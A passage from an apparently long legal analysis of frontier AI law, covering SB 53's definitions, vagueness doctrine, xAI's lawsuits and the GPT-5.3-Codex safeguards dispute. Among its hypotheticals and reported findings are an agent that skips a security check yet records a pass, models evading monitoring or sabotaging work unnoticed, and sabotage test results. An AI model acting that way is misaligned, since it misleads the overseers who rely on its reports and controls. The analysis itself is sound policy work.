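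According to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted*, the regulation applies from July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the first ruling. That is a long wait for breeders if the technique was safe all along, but the court's approach had the advantage of letting elected legislators decide when the evidence was good enough. Spranger had argued that the precautionary principle in the EU treaties limits how far legislators can relax these rules, so the new categories may also be challenged in court.

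### Defining a danger by its results

American policy on risky biological research has also moved away from lists. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and some of it makes pathogens more dangerous. A federal policy from 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His executive order described "dangerous" gain-of-function research by seven outcomes that scientists might seek or achieve.

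The deadline passed without a policy. In September 2025, the magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky work on viruses, which frustrated critics who had welcomed the order. The administration released the replacement policy on July 28, 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as replacing a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

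The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The 2025 order did not mention substantial risk. Adding it extends the ban to work by scientists who don't want one of these outcomes but could easily produce it.

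Some of the outcomes, read alone, would cover ordinary laboratory work. For example, researchers adapt human viruses to infect mice to test drugs, which changes the viruses' host range. Only the condition about consequences for society keeps such work out of the ban, so arguments over scope are likely to focus on that condition.

Scientists also have to separate banned research from "potential" dangerous research, which *could potentially* lead to a listed outcome. Agencies may fund the second kind if an independent body finds that it does not meet the main definition. A substantial risk differs from a potential result in degree, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report work that now meets that definition can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

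As well as defining the ban by outcomes, the drafters added a footnote that covers the creation of mirror organisms. These would be microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Without the footnote, a laboratory could have argued that the ban did not apply, because making a mirror organism does not obviously "enhance" an existing agent.

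The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research lets a team use AI to design a new virus on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the policy applies once the team proposes to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. The policy also mostly does not cover privately funded laboratories, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take legislation.

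### Broad words in court

After Carol Anne Bond discovered that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law's definition of a chemical weapon covered almost any chemical that can harm people or animals, unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond had no peaceful purpose, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

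In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, and six reached that result by reading the statute narrowly, for two main reasons. First, Congress does not normally take over the punishment of local crimes from the states, so the majority wanted a clear indication that it had meant to. Second, when a very broad definition creates ambiguity, a court may consider the ordinary meaning of the defined term, and an ordinary speaker would not say that Bond had used a "chemical weapon". Ebner (2014), in *The Curious Case of a Jilted Wife's "Chemical Weapon"*, calls the decision an example of how a court can alter a statute's plain meaning, which was also Justice Scalia's objection.

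The first reason does not help a developer under SB 53, because California is a state regulating conduct within its own powers, but the second might, because SB 53 does not define "weapon". If someone used a model's expert help to put pesticide in a factory canteen's food, and 60 people became seriously ill, the developer could argue from *Bond* that pesticide is a household product and not a chemical weapon. A prosecutor would answer that the Justices were struck by how trivial Bond's attack was, whereas SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds already exclude trivial attacks. The broad reading, which would count the pesticide as a chemical weapon, seems right here.

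General wording in a law can also cover a danger that was unknown when the law was written, as a dispute over engineered bacteria shows. In 1983 NIH approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce the risk of frost damage, which would have been the first deliberate release of engineered bacteria. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed before genetic engineering existed, requires an impact statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment.

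Campaigners sued, and the appeals court held that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed such a statement, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The ruling delayed the experiment, but the court did not find the bacteria dangerous, and it lifted a wider order that had stopped NIH from approving other releases. When a company later applied to test similar bacteria, the EPA reviewed evidence that they would not outcompete the natural kind and approved a small trial. A federal judge upheld that permit, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The EPA suspended it weeks later, after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its laboratory roof. The company had considered the trees a form of containment, but the EPA counted the injection as a release.

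A broad reading meant prison in *Bond*, where everyone knew how little harm the chemicals had done, but more study in *Heckler*, where nobody knew what the bacteria would do. Following that pattern, a court should be more willing to read SB 53 broadly when deciding whether a developer had to assess an unfamiliar risk than when the state seeks a large penalty. But the Act uses one definition of catastrophic risk for both purposes, and courts usually give a defined term the same meaning throughout a statute. A judge might therefore have to adjust the penalty instead of the definition.

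### When several agents act together

*California SB 53* (2025) refers to "a single incident involving a frontier model" in its definition of catastrophic risk. But companies now run large teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Suppose 100 agents break into a hospital network without human supervision, and each performs only one step.

If one hundred agents all run on the same model, they fairly clearly count as one frontier model. The Act defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so the term refers to the trained system and not to each running copy.

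The definition is harder to apply if the agents run on several companies' models and no single model carries out the whole attack. A lawyer arguing for the broad reading could start with the general rule that the singular includes the plural in California's Business and Professions Code, which contains these provisions. The Act also excludes harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. This suggests that harm caused in combination with other software, such as another company's agent, counts when the model did materially contribute.

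The narrow reading depends on the word "doing". The frontier model itself must engage in the cyberattack, and translating one document for the team doesn't count. Its developer could not easily have foreseen which other agents strangers would connect to it. The drafters also wrote "a frontier model" in the definition of catastrophic risk, but required reports of incidents "pertaining to one or more" of a developer's models. A textualist would treat that difference as deliberate.

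A court can ask whether at least one frontier model carried out a substantial part of the attack and materially contributed to the harm, without treating the team as a single model. That test would cover a model that planned the break-in and directed the others, but not the translator. A developer also could not avoid the Act by appointing another AI agent to supervise the team, because the definition requires meaningful *human* oversight.

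A team made up entirely of smaller models falls outside the Act on either reading. The threshold of more than 10^26 operations applies to a single foundation model, so ten models that each took 2 × 10^25 operations to train don't meet it, even though their combined total does. The legislature recognised in its findings that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that additional legislation might then be needed.

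### What makes an incident "single"

Insurance lawyers have argued over a similar phrase. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed about whether the two aircraft had caused one "occurrence" or two. The insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004 one jury found that most of the insurers had agreed to a form that treated losses from a "series of similar causes" as one occurrence. A second jury found two occurrences for nine insurers without that form.

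A court applying SB 53 could face the same question if a group of agents stole $3 million from each of 400 companies over three months, for a total of $1.2 billion. On the broad reading, the thefts would be a single incident above the billion-dollar threshold, because one plan produced them all. On the narrow reading, they would be 400 incidents, each far below the threshold. The drafting history strongly favours the narrow reading, because the legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have described such a series of thefts.

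The narrow reading can go too far, though. The release of one pathogen must be able to count as a single incident, even if people die of it for months on several continents, because the legislature put biological weapons first in its list of conduct. A developer might argue that an incident has to happen at one time and in one place, but that reading would exclude epidemics.

It therefore makes more sense to look for a single triggering act than for a single location. If the agents put malicious code into one software update and 400 companies install it, the damage comes from one act and the losses should be added together. The losses should not be added together if the agents choose and break into a new target each week. This distinction would be harder to apply to self-copying agents, since a court would have to decide whether each copy spreads like a virus or makes a new attack.

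### Mass harm outside the list

Some disasters could kill far more than 50 people and still not be catastrophic risks under SB 53. Consider these invented cases:

- A model gives a terrorist expert help with a conventional truck bomb, which is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A criminal uses a model to write attack code but directs every step, so the cyberattack does not lack human oversight.
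- A model that helps run a power grid makes a mistake during a heatwave, and 60 people die.

The power grid case offers the most room for a broad reading. The legislature referred in its findings to danger from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use, and a model that acts against its operator's wishes is arguably "evading the control" of its user. On the narrow reading, evading control means escaping or resisting it, and a model that misreads a sensor has done neither. Murder doesn't fit easily either, because it requires malice, which a court would struggle to find in a model's mistake, and manslaughter is not on the list.

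The narrow reading is better. If every serious malfunction counted as evading control, the legislature would not have needed to describe the other conduct so carefully. "Any of the following" also introduces a closed list, unlike the wording in *Heckler*, where Congress had used general words that could extend to a new technology. The criminal's cyberattack is even more clearly outside the definition, because the July 2025 draft covered a model that assists in a cyberattack and the final Act does not.

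All three cases could come out differently under European law. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk isn't limited to a fixed list of conduct, so a provider might have to assess the danger to a power grid for the European Commission but be free to leave it out of the framework it publishes in California.

The California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions is unlikely to close these gaps, because it covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk".

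## Checking whether a rule is clear enough to enforce

A company that loses an argument about what a statute means can still argue that the statute was too unclear for anyone to have known its meaning. American lawyers call this defect vagueness, and a court can refuse to enforce a rule it finds vague. The frontier AI statutes seem open to this argument because their drafters used general words for harms that have not happened yet.

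The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional promise that the government will not take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". A law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Suppose an attorney general could call almost any bad test result a "material" risk, and sued only the developers that had criticised the governor. Good lawyers could warn a company that it might be sued, but they couldn't stop the attorney general from singling it out.

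### Why businesses get a more lenient test

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered an Illinois village's ordinance that required shops to buy a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, which sold records as well as pipes and "roach clips" for holding the end of a marijuana cigarette, sued before the village had fined it. All eight Justices who took part upheld the ordinance.

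Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that courts tolerate more imprecision in economic regulation because its subject is usually narrow, and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. Courts are also more tolerant when the penalty is civil, because a fine does less damage than a prison sentence, and when the law requires that the defendant acted knowingly, because this protects people who break it by accident. But the test is stricter if a law threatens free speech.

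A large frontier developer is a nearly ideal candidate for the lenient test because it has ample revenue and a legal department, and it faces only civil penalties under SB 53. Two of Marshall's reasons fit less well, because SB 53 doesn't make its penalties depend on knowledge and California hasn't given any agency a general power to answer a developer's questions with binding rules.

Courts don't extend this leniency to every civil case. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down part of a deportation law. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but four Justices refused to apply "a less searching form" of the vagueness doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog. They were concerned about people who might lose their homes and families. It would be hard to make the same case for a company facing a $1 million penalty.

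### A risk that judges had to imagine

A developer's lawyer would probably begin with *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law raised the minimum sentence for this crime to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the government argued that this was risky enough to count.

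Earlier rulings had required judges to set aside what Johnson did with the shotgun, picture the "ordinary case" of the offence, and imagine how it would play out. Justice Scalia, writing for six members of the U.S. Supreme Court, found it unclear how to identify the ordinary case. He also found it unclear how much risk met the definition, because the four crimes it names differ so much in how dangerous they are. He compared the definition to the phrase "shades of red", which is clear enough alone but becomes confusing at the end of a list that runs "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue".

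The Court had tried to apply the clause four times since 2007 without finding a workable test. Scalia thought that each uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but that together they made the clause void.

SB 53 seems to have the same two problems. A judge must estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, then decide whether that chance is "material". With the shotgun, Scalia asked whether to count only the risk that it would go off by accident, or also the crimes its owner might commit later. A court considering a model that can help with weapons must similarly decide how far to trace the steps from a useful answer to a bad outcome.

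Scalia also supplied most of the state's reply. He distinguished applying an imprecise risk standard to real-world facts from applying it to "a judge-imagined abstraction", and denied that the ruling endangered the dozens of criminal laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk". The Court struck down a similar clause by five votes to four in *United States v. Davis* (2019), but the Washington Legal Foundation (2019) points out that all the Justices agreed the clause would not have been vague if Congress had made it depend on how the defendant actually committed the offence.

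Under SB 53, a judge would consider a particular developer's models and would not have to imagine an "ordinary" frontier model. Witnesses could describe what the model did in tests, which safeguards surrounded it and what its logs contained. The Act also specifies the scale of the harm, so judges would not have to guess how bad the outcome must be from a list of ill-matched examples. They would usually have to imagine only the consequences of the conduct, and not the conduct as well, as the judges did in *Johnson*. Juries also imagine consequences when they decide that a driver who hit nobody was reckless.

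But jurors know roughly what happens when a car leaves the road at 100 miles an hour, and far less about what happens after a model disables its own monitoring. The reply from real-world facts is therefore stronger for a model that has given test subjects working instructions for a toxin than for one that might some day escape control. It is weakest where there are hardly any facts, for instance if the Attorney General accused a company of playing down a risk that nobody had tried to measure.

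A court considering an unclear case might be able to hold SB 53 void even if the law is clear in other cases. Marshall had said that a business challenging an economic law before enforcement must show that the law is vague in all its applications, but Scalia rejected the idea that a few easy cases can save a law. He cited a 1921 decision in which the Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. So the state couldn't win simply by pointing out that everyone would call an engineered plague catastrophic.

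### Penalties for the first company to get it wrong

A rule can be clear enough to remain valid but too unclear to support a particular fine. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric was scrapping old transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Workers drained the transformers and flushed them with a solvent, as EPA's rules required. The company then distilled the used solvent to recycle most of it, and burned the remaining PCBs. EPA said the rules required the company to dispose of the contaminated solvent without distilling it first, and fined it $25,000.

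The court accepted EPA's reading of the rules as permissible but threw out the fine. An agency can punish a company only if someone acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements. General Electric's reading was reasonable, the wording was unclear, and EPA itself had struggled to settle on a definitive reading.

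This defence matters most when a statute is new. In the earlier example, where a chemical weapon that a model helped to make killed twelve people, a court could hold that SB 53 required a report but that the first developer to read the sentence the other way owes no penalty. The next developer would have the court's ruling as notice and could not use the same defence. A company that the enforcer had warned in writing before the deadline would also find the defence difficult, because courts treat such a warning as fair notice.

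*General Electric* concerned an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, so it doesn't apply exactly to a state attorney general enforcing a statute in state court. The underlying right to fair notice still applies, because the federal Constitution also binds the states.

### How Europe handles the same complaint

In the EU, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, so that people can foresee how they apply, especially when a breach will cost money. Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a related principle, which requires legislation to define offences and penalties clearly in advance.

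Companies that invoke these principles against fines usually lose. Degussa, a German chemical company that took part in a cartel for an animal-feed additive, argued that the European Commission's power to fine it up to 10 percent of turnover left the amount almost entirely to officials. In *Degussa v Commission* (2006), the Court of First Instance disagreed, because the law set a ceiling and required the Commission to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. From those criteria, the Commission's published guidelines and past cases, a prudent business taking legal advice could foresee roughly how large a fine would be.

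The AI Act has a lower ceiling on fines and allows them against providers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent conduct. But *Degussa* relied partly on past cases, and nobody can look up past fines under the AI Act.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides the reading of Article 49, has accepted that someone can be convicted under a law that no court has yet applied to a case like theirs. In 1988 the investor George Soros bought shares in the French bank Société Générale after a financier told him about a plan to take it over. France convicted him of insider dealing under a law that didn't clearly cover outsiders to the target company, and its courts had never decided a case quite like his. In *Soros v. France* (2011), the court upheld the conviction by four votes to three, reasoning that such an experienced investor should have recognised the risk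 and been especially careful. A frontier developer that argued in its defence that the AI Act was new would get the same answer, though the narrow vote suggests that this reasoning has limits.

### What courts have said about technology laws

The first important ruling on the clarity of an AI transparency law came on March 4, 2026. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems, covering twelve topics such as the sources of the data and whether it includes personal information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it compelled speech, took the company's trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

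In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning on vagueness. He conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that a precise list of required information follows it. xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, so a developer could never know what else to include. Bernal replied that an incomplete list was probably enough, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had upheld laws that listed no factors. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", although its own complaint used the word without difficulty.

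Bernal held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the evidence so far, not that the law was clear. He left some questions open, including whether data used for "training" differs from data used in "development". xAI had also asked whether it must describe systems it licensed from others, but it had not alleged that it licensed any. Because xAI was challenging the law only as it applied to its own business, Bernal said he would not decide that question unless the company actually faced it.

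The judge did let xAI bring the case. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had published a limited summary the day after it sued and clearly did not want to disclose more, while the state would not rule out enforcing the law.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The duty to publish remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

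Bernal's ruling should help California defend the frontier AI framework, because SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, much as AB 2013 lists twelve for the summary. The ruling helps less with the definitions of risk, because a developer can look up which data it used but has to predict whether a catastrophe will happen. Bernal also required a real dispute, so a developer whose models have never deceived it may be unable to ask a court what "deceptive techniques" means. The phrase's meaning could then stay uncertain until the first incident, when the developer will have 15 days to decide whether to report it.

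Free speech challenges may threaten these laws more than vagueness challenges. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treated the complaint as a preview of arguments that could be used against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling for xAI on vagueness would probably endanger other AI transparency laws less than a broad ruling on speech. But the two arguments are connected. If a court decides that a safety framework is compelled speech with strong constitutional protection, *Hoffman Estates* suggests that the court should also apply a stricter vagueness test.

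California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's use of online services, shows how this can happen. It required companies to write reports on whether their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement blocked because it made companies give the state their opinions about harmful speech, and sent much of the rest of the dispute back to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That court blocked the law again in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

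The design code also banned using a child's personal data in a way that a company "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. This wording is more open than SB 53's because it has no casualty figure, and something that upsets a six-year-old may not harm a seventeen-year-old. The knowledge requirement doesn't make the rule clearer, because a company can't know that something is "materially detrimental" without first knowing what the phrase means. SB 53 is easier to defend on this point because its figure of 50 deaths has an agreed meaning.

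xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) dates that suit to April 9, 2026 and describes it as alleging constitutional violations. The Colorado law, as enacted in 2024, required "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination by algorithms, so a ruling on its clarity could matter for frontier AI, where "foreseeable" does similar work. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 itself is vague.

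### Four uncertain phrases and their cures

The phrase "materially contribute" leaves unclear how large a contribution must be. A legislature could define a material contribution as one that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, but tests can't measure a model's effect that precisely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 novices attempt a harmless substitute task with a model's help and 20 without it, and that four succeed in the first group and two in the second. The success rate is twice as high with the model. But if the model made no difference and the same six people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would still put at least four of them in the model's group about one time in three.

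Guidance with worked examples would be more useful than a number. An official could describe a model that repeats a textbook, one that corrects a failed experiment and one that designs a new pathogen, and explain which of them contribute materially. *Johnson* shows that badly matched examples can make a phrase less clear, so the examples should differ in how much the model helps and in little else.

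An AI agent told to run a security check before changing some code might skip the check and record that the code passed. This could be a mistake or an example of what the statute calls "deceptive techniques." The statute refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls, which suggests that the model's aim matters, and a court would find it very hard to decide what a model intended.

A definition could avoid this problem by relying on what investigators can observe. It might cover any output or action that gives the developer a false picture of what the model did and so defeats a control, unless the evidence indicates a random error. If the agent falsely records a pass only when a real check would have failed, that pattern is evidence against random error. Industry standards could then specify which logs to keep and which comparisons to run.

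The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the most vulnerable to a challenge under *Johnson*, because it combines an uncertain estimate with an uncertain threshold. The best fix is to tie it to facts. Guidance could treat the risk as materially increased whenever an incident disproves an assumption the developer relied on when it judged the model safe enough to use. For example, if a company assumed that its monitoring would catch sabotage, and a model then sabotaged something unnoticed, a judge could compare the assumption with the logs without estimating any probability.

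A safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who takes a specified step, would give developers less to fear from the remaining doubt. For example, it could prevent a prompt, good-faith report from being used as an admission that the developer had broken the law. Officials would receive some reports of trivial events, but that seems acceptable because there are only a few large frontier developers and learning about early near misses is so valuable.

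The word "reasonable" appears in New York's test for when the reporting period begins, and in SB 53's exception for a developer's good-faith statements about risk that were "reasonable under the circumstances". It is the least likely of the four terms to fail for vagueness, because courts have applied it for centuries, though a new industry has no agreed picture of a reasonable developer. Technical standards can supply one, but common practice in the industry should not settle what counts as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners responsible anyway, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

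A safe harbour for companies that follow a technical standard should expire unless someone updates the standard. Under the children's design code, a company in substantial compliance got written notice of an alleged violation and 90 days to fix it before the state could sue. That approach would work well for a missing section in a published framework, but not for an incident that officials needed to hear about within a day.

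A knowledge requirement would ease the uncertainty in all four phrases, and *Hoffman Estates* gives it weight. The serious drawback is that developers would have a reason not to run the test if the state could penalise them only for risks they actually knew about. Legislators could avoid this by covering what the developer "should have known", as the design code did with "has reason to know", but that brings back the question of what a reasonable developer would have found out.

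### Clear rules and unfamiliar dangers

Each way of making the law more precise also limits it to what its drafters could foresee. Developers could easily tell from a 2026 list of deceptive techniques what the law covers, but the list might be useless by 2028. An open-ended phrase would cover new techniques, but a developer might learn that only from a lawsuit. The German judges in *Kalkar* accepted an open-ended standard for nuclear safety largely because fixed limits would have gone out of date.

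The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), offered a way to choose between rules and standards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to work out the answers beforehand, but less work to apply, because people don't have to work out the answer in each case. Rules are therefore better for conduct that happens often and in much the same form. Standards are better when conduct is rare and varied, because most of the answers worked out in advance would never be needed.

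On that reasoning, the American legislatures chose fairly well between fixed requirements and open wording. Developers publish transparency reports with every new frontier model, so it makes sense to fix the reports' contents and dates. Dangerous incidents are rarer and harder to predict, so open wording suits them better. But because incidents are rare, there are few rulings to clarify that wording, and developers depend more on what officials publish beforehand.

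New York is better placed than California to provide this, because its new office can write rules and revise them as models change. California's Attorney General could still publish the state's interpretation of the four phrases. It would not bind a judge, but Marshall wrote in *Hoffman Estates* that a federal court considering whether a state law is vague must consider any narrowing interpretation from the agency that enforces it. A developer that followed the published interpretation would also have a strong fair-notice defence if the state later changed it.

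## Reading a company's safety framework as a legal duty

Official guidance can clarify the wording of SB 53, but much of what a large developer has to do appears only in the frontier AI framework it writes itself. A court that enforces the framework has to interpret the defendant's own promises.

### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, but the company chooses the danger thresholds and the safeguards. The Attorney General can then sue if the company departs from what it published. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims.

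The company can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. AGORA's copy of the Act does not require that the justification be sound or that anyone approve the change. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

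The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about whether it has followed its framework. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

The good-faith exception protects only statements. Suppose a company honestly misreads its framework, leaves out a safeguard and announces that it has complied. The exception may excuse the announcement, but not the missing safeguard. The company's honesty would then mainly affect the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

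### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. OpenAI treated it as High anyway because it couldn't rule this out. It had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

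The framework's table of requirements for a High rating in cybersecurity includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment". An appendix gives examples of these safeguards. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging their research. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and thereby breaking SB 53.

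OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It wrote in the system card that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" such autonomy, but had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and would clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes.

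California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on the dispute since. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). But the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the Hugging Face breach, and its caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

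A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI wrote it before the Act passed and aimed it at disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, far above the Act's threshold of 50 people. But in the replies Nolan reports, the company defended its reading of the document and didn't argue that it fell outside the Act.

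### Reading across the table

Read as ordinary English, the disputed entry contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment". The entry above it, on safeguards against misuse, has a different condition, external deployment, so the drafters knew how to add a condition. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model that could get round its sandboxing or monitoring, and also had long-range autonomy, could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

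People don't normally treat the reason for a rule as an extra condition for applying it. A no-smoking notice at a petrol station may explain that a cigarette can ignite fuel vapour, but the ban still applies to a customer who shows that there is no vapour in the air.

OpenAI's best reply is that people read the safeguards in a table together with the risks in the same row. The risk column has two paragraphs, one about hackers misusing the model and one about the model escaping OpenAI's controls. The misalignment safeguards address the second risk, and the paragraph describing that risk mentions autonomy. OpenAI can also point to the heading above the safeguards, which uses the word "guidelines", although each safeguards entry begins with "Require".

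Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and the blog post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* agrees. Both probably overstate their case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post written when the framework was new, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". The post predates the dispute by ten months, so it had no stake in the outcome, and it reached the same reading as the Midas Project with some doubt. The grammar favours the Midas Project's reading, but not conclusively.

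### Who has to show that the model lacks autonomy

In the framework, OpenAI says it aims to hold back very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Autonomy is relevant to this because a model that can't act alone for long has less chance of sabotaging anything.

But the framework already deals with this point elsewhere, by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. So on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's limits, but it would have had to set out the evidence in a safeguards report for its internal Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't need that report once it had concluded that the model lacked autonomy.

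The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI reported that the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. But *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* notes that the model scored 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, one of OpenAI's substitute tests for autonomy, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when instructed to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do.

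OpenAI treated the hacking ability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The blog post argues that OpenAI should have been equally cautious about both. That would fit the framework's aim better, although OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and had not yet set a threshold for it. If the company can't measure autonomy, it seems a modest precaution to require a written case that the model lacks it.

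### Counting doubt against the drafter

California's Civil Code requires courts to interpret an uncertain contract term against the party that caused the uncertainty, but only after other methods have failed to resolve it. Judges often use this rule against insurance companies, which write their policies and could have made them clearer.

A safety framework binds the company because a statute makes it binding, not because anyone agreed to it in return for something, as they would with a contract. The reason for reading ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them still applies fairly well, because OpenAI chose the framework's words and the public couldn't negotiate them. Railway and telephone tariffs are a closer precedent. The companies wrote these lists of charges and conditions and filed them with regulators, and the law then held the companies to them. American courts generally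 read an ambiguous tariff against the company that filed it.

Tariff cases usually decided what a customer owed, but a case under SB 53 could end in a penalty. When a rule that carries a penalty is unclear, courts tend to read it in the defendant's favour. General Electric escaped its fine because it couldn't have known what EPA's rules required. OpenAI would find that defence harder to use because it wrote the unclear sentence and had almost ten months to correct it before the release.

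The Act tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, but that instruction applies to the statute, not to each company's framework. When two readings of a sentence in a framework are equally plausible, a court could reasonably choose the one less favorable to the company that wrote it, then allow for any remaining doubt when it sets the penalty.

### Asking the author

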